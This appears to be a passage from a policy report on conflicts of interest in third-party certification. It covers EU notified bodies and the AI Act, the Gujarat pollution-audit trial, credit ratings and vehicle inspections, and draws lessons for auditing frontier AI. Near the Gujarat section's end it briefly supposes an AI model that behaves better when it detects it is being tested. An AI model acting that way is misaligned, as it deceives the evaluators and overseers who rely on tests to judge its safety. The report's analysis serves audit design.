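| Designated bodies | 36 | 42 | 50 | 52 |
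| Applications | 8,120 | 17,846 | 28,037 | 33,107 |
| Certificates | 1,990 | 5,599 | 10,497 | 17,507 |
| Applications per certificate | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The difference between applications and certificates overstates the backlog, because it includes applications that certifiers refused or manufacturers withdrew, and because one application can lead to several certificates. Even so, the certifiers evidently fell far behind and then began to catch up. They issued about 3,600 certificates in the first of these years and 7,000 in the last. The number of certifiers grew much less, so most of the increase came from each one issuing more certificates.

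Designation alone added little capacity at first. By February 2026, a quarter of the 52 bodies had not yet issued a certificate covering both a manufacturer's quality system and its product. Of those that had, 92% said a new certificate took more than a year from signing the contract, and 41% said it took more than 18 months.

The certifiers weren't responsible for all of this delay. Only 14 of the 52 said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to speed up these reviews, estimates that assessing the technical documents takes six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time. Reviewers spend most of the remaining months questioning the manufacturer and waiting for answers.

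The queue became dangerous because the old certificates had expiry dates. McCarty (2022) reported in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* that in November 2022 more than 17,000 of them were due to expire by the end of 2024. By that date the certifiers had issued about 6,800 first-time certificates under the new regulation. One new certificate may replace several old ones, but that probably wouldn't close such a large gap. Lawmakers facing this shortfall must either extend the deadline or let useful devices leave the market because nobody has had time to assess them.

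More than half of medical device companies in the EU still reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission, cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. For a patient who needed one of the dropped products, the effect is similar to that of a notified body wrongly failing it.

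The EU's next remedy is a set of time limits. According to the Conformo.ai release, notified bodies will face binding maximum assessment times from February 2027, and a cap on how often they can stop the clock to question a manufacturer. From 2028 they will also have to publish their median times. The limits should help where certifiers are merely slow. But a reviewer who has no pauses left and still has doubts must either grant the certificate or refuse it, and the client will complain only if she refuses.

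None of these figures measures whether certificates have become more reliable. Notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications (about 3%) by February 2026, but this doesn't measure reliability either, because the most common reasons they gave were that the product fell outside their designation or that the application was incomplete. Only back-checks of certified devices could show whether false passes have become rarer since PIP.

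### Which AI products need a notified body

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't require an outside assessor for most of the uses it lists. Developers of hiring software, for example, assess their own systems. New York City's law, despite its weaknesses, at least requires employers to hire an outside assessor.

Biometric systems, including those that identify people at a distance or infer emotions from faces or voices, are the main exception on the list. If official EU standards exist and Northgate has followed them in full, it may assess its own biometric product. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Until the standards are finished, every such product needs an outside assessment, so delays increase the demand for notified bodies.

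Northgate cannot choose its certifier if it intends the system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, because a public supervisory authority then acts as the notified body. Lawmakers thus kept the client-pays model for commercial biometrics but removed it for uses where mistakes could deprive people of their liberty.

A second group is AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the law for that product, and if that procedure requires a notified body, the same body also assesses the AI.

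A certificate lasts up to four years for biometric systems and five for products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But a system that keeps learning after release can change without one if the developer described the changes in advance, so the certifier has to judge those changes before they happen.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, including hiring. It must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage could keep self-assessment in place indefinitely.

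### What a certifier has to prove

To be designated, Harrow needs permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, the law sets no minimum number of years or audits, so much depends on how demanding the national authority is. Designation, like accreditation, covers only the kinds of work it specifies.

Harrow must be independent of Northgate and its competitors. It must not help design or market high-risk AI, or do consultancy that could conflict with its judgement. These rules reduce *V*, as the ISO/IEC rules do. But the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies don't limit how much of Harrow's income can come from one client, which could matter while there are few biometric developers to assess.

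Harrow may subcontract parts of the work if the subcontractor meets the same requirements and Northgate consents. Harrow stays fully responsible for the result. Requiring consent protects Northgate's secrets, but it also lets Northgate reject a specialist with a reputation for being difficult.

Harrow must carry liability insurance unless its government takes on the liability. Insurance could let victims recover more than a small firm's assets. It also protects Harrow from the cost of its mistakes, though an insurer that expected large claims would have a reason to charge careless certifiers more.

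Notified bodies must take account of a client's size and try to keep costs down for micro and small enterprises, without becoming less rigorous. If Harrow charges a small firm less for the same work, it has to recover the difference from larger clients or accept a lower profit.

The law also lets a certifier's properly issued certificates stay valid for nine months after it loses its designation, and sometimes longer, if the authorities see no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the products. This should make it easier for an authority to close a bad certifier, because closure wouldn't immediately put its clients out of business. But the arrangement works only if another body has time to take them on, and if only two bodies assess biometrics, closing one could double the other's workload.

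### Certifier capacity and the postponed deadlines

In October 2025 Team-NB warned that a shortage of notified bodies could hinder the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from faster designation, but they had also recently seen a law take effect before the certifiers were ready.

DEKRA, a large German testing company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it to assess biometric AI. DEKRA (2026) says it was the first to receive such accreditation under the AI Act. Accreditation is only evidence supporting an application for designation, though Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* describes DEKRA as "officially authorized" to assess biometric AI.

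DEKRA urged developers to obtain certification before the high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Certifier capacity was one reason, though apparently a secondary one. The regulation's preamble mainly cites late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities, but it also mentions delays in setting up national systems for assessing products. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2026) more directly lists delays in designating assessment bodies among the bottlenecks raised in the Commission's consultations. The late establishment of national authorities contributes to these delays, because a country without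 a notifying authority can't designate assessment bodies.

The Commission had proposed that the duties should start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Developers now know when to be ready, but the duties will apply even if there are too few certifiers. Because of the delay, certifiers that invested early have to pay specialists for another 16 months before anyone is obliged to use their services, and some may decide to wait.

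The rules for AI in products could produce another queue. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them, if their existing approval covered the necessary independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. If many of the 52 medical-device bodies apply near the deadline, the authorities will have about six months to process them, whereas designation under the MDR took years. The EU has created a single application and a unified assessment to speed this up, and the authorities will already know these applicants.

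Products that reach the market before the deadline can stay there, and the manufacturer can keep selling identical units without a new certificate unless the design changes significantly. This reduces the initial workload, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to release products just before the rules apply.

### Frontier models outside the system

Notified bodies assess high-risk systems, and a frontier model does not count as one just because it is powerful. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. No notified body would have to examine a Northgate model before its release, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

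The Commission also takes over some assessments that would otherwise go to a notified body. If Northgate builds a biometric product on its own general-purpose model and the law requires an outside assessment, the Omnibus generally makes the Commission responsible for it. Northgate then can't shop for a lenient assessor, but the Commission would be assessing products it also supervises, a combination of roles much like the one Brundage and colleagues wanted to avoid. The Commission would also need its own specialists, and the Omnibus calls for permanent staff with technical expertise without saying how many.

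Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they meet their obligations by relying on a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Unlike following an official standard, following a code doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies.

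The AI Act's designation scheme doesn't extend to people who evaluate these models. Its categories cover AI in regulated products and biometric systems, and the technologies behind them.

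## The Gujarat experiment on choosing and paying auditors

European manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, and it is unclear how many false passes result. Four economists measured false passes in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants also chose and paid their auditors. They then stopped about half of the plants, picked at random, from choosing or paying their auditors, to see whether the auditors became more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, which the economists ran with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

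### Qualified auditors and invented readings

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered polluting plants to have outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, a non-profit that pays for evaluations of public programmes, helped to fund the experiment. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

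The formal safeguards were much stronger than New York City's. The Board certified each four-person audit team, required degrees in relevant sciences, and renewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But hardly anyone checked the readings, and the Board considered them so unreliable that it reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

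The price of an audit suggested that the Board was right. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required samples. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for 3ie by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, says that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

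The researchers measured how inaccurate the reports were by using back-checks, in which staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it.

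The back-checks didn't show the same bunching. They found only 19% of plants just below the limit and 59% above it. Honest audit readings could also have bunched if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, but then the back-checks would have bunched too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors probably missed these because writing down a number just under the limit costs less than measuring a low one.

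### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The researchers began with 633 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that seemed to need an audit, and randomly assigned half to a new scheme. They then removed the plants that turned out not to need one, which left 233 in the new scheme and 240 in the old. The trial covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

An auditor profits from leniency when the chance of losing the client by being strict, times the client's value, exceeds the chance that the leniency is discovered, times the resulting loss. The new scheme changed all four of these quantities.

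| Change | How it worked | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, which had to accept it | Lowers *p* |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The auditor received 45,000 rupees ($900) whatever it reported | Lowers *V*, may raise *L* |
| Back-checks | Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks | Raises *d* |
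| Pay for accuracy, second year only | The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Raises *L* |

Under random assignment, a plant couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and auditors no longer gained clients in the scheme by being known for leniency. The plant also had no fee to withhold, although it could still offer a bribe.

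The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than the old average, but the researchers estimate that an auditor who had previously invented readings would have spent an extra 26,000 to take real ones. The fee made honest work affordable, but inventing readings was still more profitable because the auditor could keep the extra money.

An audit team with the maximum of 15 plants made 45 visits a year and could expect back-checks on one in five, or about nine. A team that invented most of its readings was therefore almost certain to get caught. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, although auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme. In the second year, the least accurate auditors received 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate.

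### How much the auditors and the plants changed

Under the old system, back-checks found 55.7% of all pollution readings within the legal limit, while auditors reported 84.5%. The gap of 28.8 percentage points is the study's measure of false compliance. The new scheme reduced it by 23.4 points, or 81%.

These figures also give rough error rates for the auditors, if we assume that they never reported a clean reading as a violation. (The figures for the new scheme come from adding the study's estimated effects to the averages for the old one.)

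| | Old system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that auditors caught | 35% | 86% |
| Share of "within the limit" reports that were false | 34% | 8% |

A third of the old system's favourable readings were therefore false, even though every auditor had a certificate from the Board.

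Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new scheme, so the change didn't come from recruiting better auditors. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to.

The evidence that auditors' reports became more accurate is weaker for pollution levels than for compliance. Under the old system, auditors' pollution readings were 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-check readings, and the new scheme removed about 70% of this gap. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the estimated reduction fell to about half of the gap and was no longer statistically significant.

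About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the study found a clear reduction only in water pollution, and the 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

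The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the Board punished violations, which gave those plants the most reason to respond to accurate audits. The Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

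In a typical year, about 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report, and the new scheme didn't significantly change that share. There are signs that under the old system these plants included some of the worst polluters, much as some New York employers with bad results may have withheld their audits.

The researchers separately tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. Extra visits by retired Board staff more than doubled the number of inspections, and the Board cited more plants for violations. According to preliminary results in the 3ie report, pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of better audits, so it doesn't show that better audits work better than more inspections.

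### Which of the changes worked

Every plant in the new scheme got the whole package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The researchers measured the 81% reduction at the end of the second year, so it also includes the effect of paying for accuracy.

Together, random assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks seem to have worked even without that pay. Auditors in the new scheme reported higher pollution from the start of the first year. Their readings then fell gradually, presumably as the plants cleaned up.

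When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, readings in the new scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the pay itself had an effect. That is the most natural explanation, but all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at the same time, leaving no comparison group without the new pay. The researchers had also shown each auditor how it would have scored in the first year, and the number of participating firms rose from 18 in the first year to 27 in the second, so feedback or new firms could explain part of the increase.

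The researchers also found what they call tentative evidence that back-checks work on their own. Near the end of the trial, the engineers began checking plants in the old system, where nobody had expected it. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at their other old-system plants. If this result holds up, raising *d* helps even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

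There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment, only a plausible argument that each measure needs the others. Without random assignment, plants would still shop for lenient auditors, and without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. The trial therefore supports Koivula and Tlaie's proposed pooled fund for AI only if the fund also checks its assessors' work.

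### What the scheme cost and who paid

The 3ie report estimates that proper audits cost an extra $400 per plant per year and that back-checks add another $180. For 233 plants, the total is about $135,000 a year, less than half of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a single AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer.

The researchers put the gross cost at around $1,300 per plant, including some spending on pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive. In the 3ie report, they say they can't rule out that the scheme made society no better off.

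The funders included 3ie, the US National Science Foundation and several university research programmes. The International Growth Centre paid for the survey that measured the auditors' accuracy, according to its *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*. The money in the central pool was also raised for the study, so the trial provides no evidence on whether companies would pay into such a pool. The researchers suggested that the Board charge the plants and treat non-payment as an offence.

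### Gujarat's reform without the back-checks

The Board's leaders approved the new scheme in 2012, but the High Court did not approve it until 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

The 2015 scheme also called for academic experts to recheck auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, Board officials were still reading the reports themselves and not sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the Board had adopted the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie had no reason to invent this shortcoming, since it had funded the trial and was describing its influence.

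Gujarat thus lowered *p* but did little to raise *d*. No plant in the trial had random assignment without back-checks, so we can't tell from its results how well this version works. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. In August 2025 the national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules, under which a designated agency certifies, registers and monitors auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary from an exam-coaching company. A legal commentary, Law and Other Things' *The Environment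 Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

In Surat, the same researchers later helped test a market in pollution permits that relies on instruments instead of visiting auditors. Sensors at 344 factories sent live readings of particle emissions, and half the factories joined the market. J-PAL reports that the factories in the market cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the others. Both groups had sensors, so the reduction came from the market and not from the monitoring alone.

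### From chimneys to frontier models

Random assignment should work even with very few auditors. If a public body randomly picks one of three firms to audit Northgate each year, Harrow has a one-in-three chance of getting the job, whatever it wrote in its last report. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to auditors the developer has not selected. *Outsider Oversight* favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or paying them from a central fund.

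Assignments of more than a year might work better than an annual draw, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, because knowledge of the company is lost each time the auditor changes. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that public appointment could cause delays, and that conflicts remain if the auditor sells the company other services. If there were only three firms to draw from, excluding one with such a contract would leave two.

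A more serious difference is that a pollution auditor can take a sample where the wastewater leaves the plant, while Harrow would see only what Northgate showed it, as it would under a pooled fund. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* points out that private auditors may get less access than a public body with legal authority. Whoever assigns the auditor would therefore also need the power to make the developer cooperate.

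The lesson about fees applies readily to AI safety audits. Gujarat's plants paid too little for a proper audit and often didn't get one. If a fund pays Harrow only enough to repeat Northgate's written quiz, it is unlikely to get a laboratory trial.

Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI audit but not others. A second team could count how many times Northgate ran its biology test, or confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. These questions have a correct answer, as a pollution measurement does. But if Harrow concludes that the model gives a novice no useful help with a biological weapon, a second team can only offer another opinion. Nobody would know which team was wrong if they disagreed, and both could reach the same wrong conclusion by relying on the same bad test.

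The small number of audits is also a problem. If one audit in five were back-checked, an auditor with four clients, each audited once a year, would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of going the whole year without a back-check. Checking half of all audits would reduce this to about 6%. With a dozen developers, that would require six repeat audits a year, which would cost about $6 million at Brundage and colleagues' minimum price for AAL-2.

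Finding people to do these repeat audits would be harder than paying for them. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were not allowed to audit the plants they back-checked, so they weren't competing for the auditors' work. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, each would be checking a rival. The checker might exaggerate the rival's mistakes to win business, or treat them leniently, as accreditors can in peer evaluation. Government institutes and trained academics would be better placed to do the repeat audits.

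Of the Gujarat reforms, pay for accuracy transfers least well to AI auditing. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the back-checks because auditors and back-checkers measured the same quantity in the same way. An AI auditor whose pay depended on agreeing with a second team would do best by choosing the test that team was likely to choose. It could lose money by finding a danger that everyone else had missed, which is the most valuable thing an auditor can do. Pay for accuracy would be safer if it covered only factual matters, such as whether the auditor had listed every test the company ran.

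If developers continue to choose and pay their auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest that publishing the terms of the audit and following industry standards may improve the audit's quality. The result from the old-system plants is a reason to add back-checks as well, at least for the facts.

Auditing was also easier in one respect in Gujarat than it is for AI, because an unannounced back-check would expose a plant that ran its filters only on the day of a scheduled visit. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test might detect an unannounced one too.

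Even the full package would probably reduce false passes in frontier AI audits by less than 81%. Auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to do it properly. Some errors in AI audits occur because nobody has yet invented a test that would catch the problem, and better incentives for auditors can't fix that. A similar trial is also unlikely to show the real figure, because a dozen developers would allow only six in each group.

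## Credit rating agencies, issuer payment and the effect of competition

The Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid the auditors, but it didn't test what happens when more auditors compete for the same clients. Credit ratings provide evidence on both payment and competition. A company that borrows by selling bonds usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate them, and economists can compare decades of ratings with the defaults that followed.

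### What a rating certifies

A credit rating predicts how likely a borrower is to default and how much its lenders would recover if it did. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Ratings of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate bonds, mostly railroad bonds, in 1909. The ratings had no legal force and contained little that wasn't already public. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that when Moody rated a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

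The law later made ratings much more important. In 1936 an American bank regulator banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rules and accepted only those from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to Carrier Management (2013). The SEC calls the agencies it recognises "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs), and by 2008 there were ten. Many pension funds and money market funds can buy only investment-grade bonds, and insurers need less capital to hold higher-rated bonds.

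When rules restrict investors to bonds with certain ratings, those ratings could affect demand even if they contained no information (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024). A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can't buy one rated BB+, however safe its manager thinks it is. Regulatory recognition therefore protects an inaccurate agency from some of the consequences of its mistakes. An AI auditor could benefit in the same way if developers needed its certificate to limit their liability, because they would keep buying certificates even if nobody believed them.

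### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the agencies switched to charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, at about the time photocopying became cheap. Subscribers could then easily pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid.

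Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. To test whether issuer payment affects ratings, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

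In a summary of their study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. This reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid larger fees.

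Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy can't explain the result. The comparison doesn't show which agency was right before 1974, and S&P may have been too strict. But if S&P was correcting that, it had no obvious reason to do so only where the conflict of interest was greatest. The study is good evidence that payment influences ratings, although the effect was modest and the study covers only one agency's switch.

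### How shopping inflates honest ratings

An issuer that chooses its raters may also be able to choose which of their ratings to publish. This can inflate published ratings even if every rater is honest.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70 out of 100 and needs 75 to count as investment grade. Each rater is honest but imprecise, and equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80. The issuer asks several raters for preliminary scores and publishes only the highest.

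| Raters consulted | Average published score | Chance of reaching 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 74.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 76.7 | 70% |
| 5 | 78.6 | 87% |

The bias comes entirely from the issuer's selection. Each rater's errors average out to zero, so a supervisor who examined all of any one rater's work would find no bias.

The same arithmetic applies when a client shops for a certificate. If each auditor independently catches a share *c* of faulty clients, the chance that a faulty client who quietly tries *n* auditors is caught by all of them, and so gets no certificate, is *c*ⁿ. Three auditors that each catch 60% of faulty clients would together stop only 22% of them, and three that each catch 95% would stop 86%. If the auditors all use the same tests and make the same mistakes, the client gains less from shopping, but a second opinion is also worth little to anyone else.

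Skreta and Veldkamp modelled rating shopping in 2009 and concluded that complex assets make it worse, because raters' scores for them vary more. In the example, if the possible scores were 68, 70 and 72, consulting three raters would raise the average published score by only 1.3 points instead of 6.7. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) also allowed for deliberate leniency, and found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. According to Becker and Milbourn's summary, more competition makes the problem worse in both models. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three raters could subtract 6.7 points from the published score, but investors seldom know how many raters an issuer has tried.

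Ratings shopping works only if the issuer can suppress ratings it dislikes. Issuers of ordinary American corporate bonds mostly can't do this, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all such bonds from public accounts, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out of pools of home loans, can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding information about the loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis blamed the agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds, according to Carrier Management.

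A frontier developer has the same advantage as an issuer of mortgage-backed securities, because it controls what auditors see and confidentiality terms can hide an audit that the developer cut short. If auditors had to register every engagement when it begins, readers could at least count the audits that had no published verdict.

### Ratings after Fitch's growth

Ratings shopping matters little for corporate bonds, so they are a good place to look for whether competition also leads agencies to lower their own standards. S&P and Moody's had long dominated this market when Fitch began to expand in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where they faced more competition.

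Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one firm in nine when they compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its finances. Ratings also became less closely related to the returns investors demanded on the bonds.

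The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Higher ratings alone would do little harm if everyone knew that an A now meant what an A− used to mean.

Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. For example, Fitch might have grown most in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found, however, that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew most. Fitch's growth also had no clear relation to an industry's profits or demand for debt. These checks help but can't exclude every other explanation, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015),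 in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the result with their own controls for Fitch's non-random entry.

The effect of competition seems to depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It would be unwise to rely on evidence from bond ratings alone.

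### Car inspections in New York and Chile

Vehicle emissions tests are simpler than ratings, and there are far more of them. New York State licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price.

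The test reads the car's diagnostic computer. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the stored fault codes just before the test, so that the computer doesn't have time to detect the fault again. This is easier with cars from 2000 or earlier because the rules let them pass with two of the computer's self-checks incomplete, while newer cars are allowed only one.

Bennett and colleagues found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, controlling for the car's model, age, mileage and area. The average pass rate was 93%, so each additional rival led a station to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was larger for the older cars that are easier to manipulate, which suggests cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more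 lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch.

The study provides a rough measure of how much repeat business a strict auditor loses. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The station risked much more than the test fee, because servicing and repairs for a typical family car could bring in over $2,000 a year. Most of *V*, the value of the client's future business, came from other services, as with an AI auditor that also sells monitoring software.

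New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its stations in 2010, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Leniency still rose with competition, so supervision at that level did not remove the incentive to be lenient.

The effect in New York is small, but a study of Chile suggests this is because most New York stations already had plenty of competition. About half of Chile's local inspection markets have a single firm, and the government decides when another may enter. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to measure what happened when a new firm entered.

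When a competitor entered, a vehicle's chance of passing its whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, which roughly halved the failure rate. The effect was strongest where a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new station opened, presumably because the existing firm wanted a reputation for easy passes before its customers had a choice.

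Barahona and colleagues also report that air pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor. This effect is surprisingly large, since cars are only one source of pollution, and it needs confirmation. The rise in pass rates is more convincing because it comes from comparing the same vehicles and the same firms before and after a competitor entered.

They propose giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by public tender. Firms would still compete for the contract, but a driver couldn't take a failed car to a rival. Where one firm per market isn't politically feasible, they suggest assigning drivers to stations, much as Gujarat assigned plants to auditors.

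### How far reputation restrains leniency

Defenders of client payment reply that a rating agency depends on its reputation, because issuers won't pay for ratings that investors don't believe. Moody's executives have often said so, but they have an interest in the claim. A 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison provides better evidence, which Becker and Milbourn describe as strong evidence that reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at S&P and Moody's. Its data begin when Fitch was only starting to grow and end in 2002, so reputation may have restrained two dominant agencies and then restrained them less as they faced more competition.

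Becker and Milbourn think this is the most likely explanation for their results. An agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it, and a new competitor reduces those profits. Competition therefore lowers *L*, an auditor's loss if its leniency is discovered, as well as raising *p*, the chance that a strict auditor loses a client.

Suppose an auditor, Harrow, has a 50% chance of losing $4 million of business if it fails its client Northgate in an audit. If Harrow is lenient instead, it has a 15% chance of being found out, which would cost it $20 million through damage to its reputation. Honesty then has an expected cost of $2 million, less than the $3 million for leniency. If a new competitor raises the chance of losing Northgate to 60% and halves the value of Harrow's reputation, the expected cost of honesty rises to $2.4 million and that of leniency falls to $1.5 million.

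If competition also halved the fees Harrow could earn from Northgate, the cost of honesty would fall to $1.2 million, making it the cheaper choice again. Some models also predict that competition strengthens a supplier's incentive to protect its reputation, since customers can punish a bad supplier only if they can switch to another.

An agency's reputation also responds slowly to the accuracy of its bond ratings. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature, and a single default doesn't prove that a rating was wrong, because sound borrowers sometimes default through bad luck. For the most serious AI risks, there may never be evidence to show whether an auditor's judgment was right.

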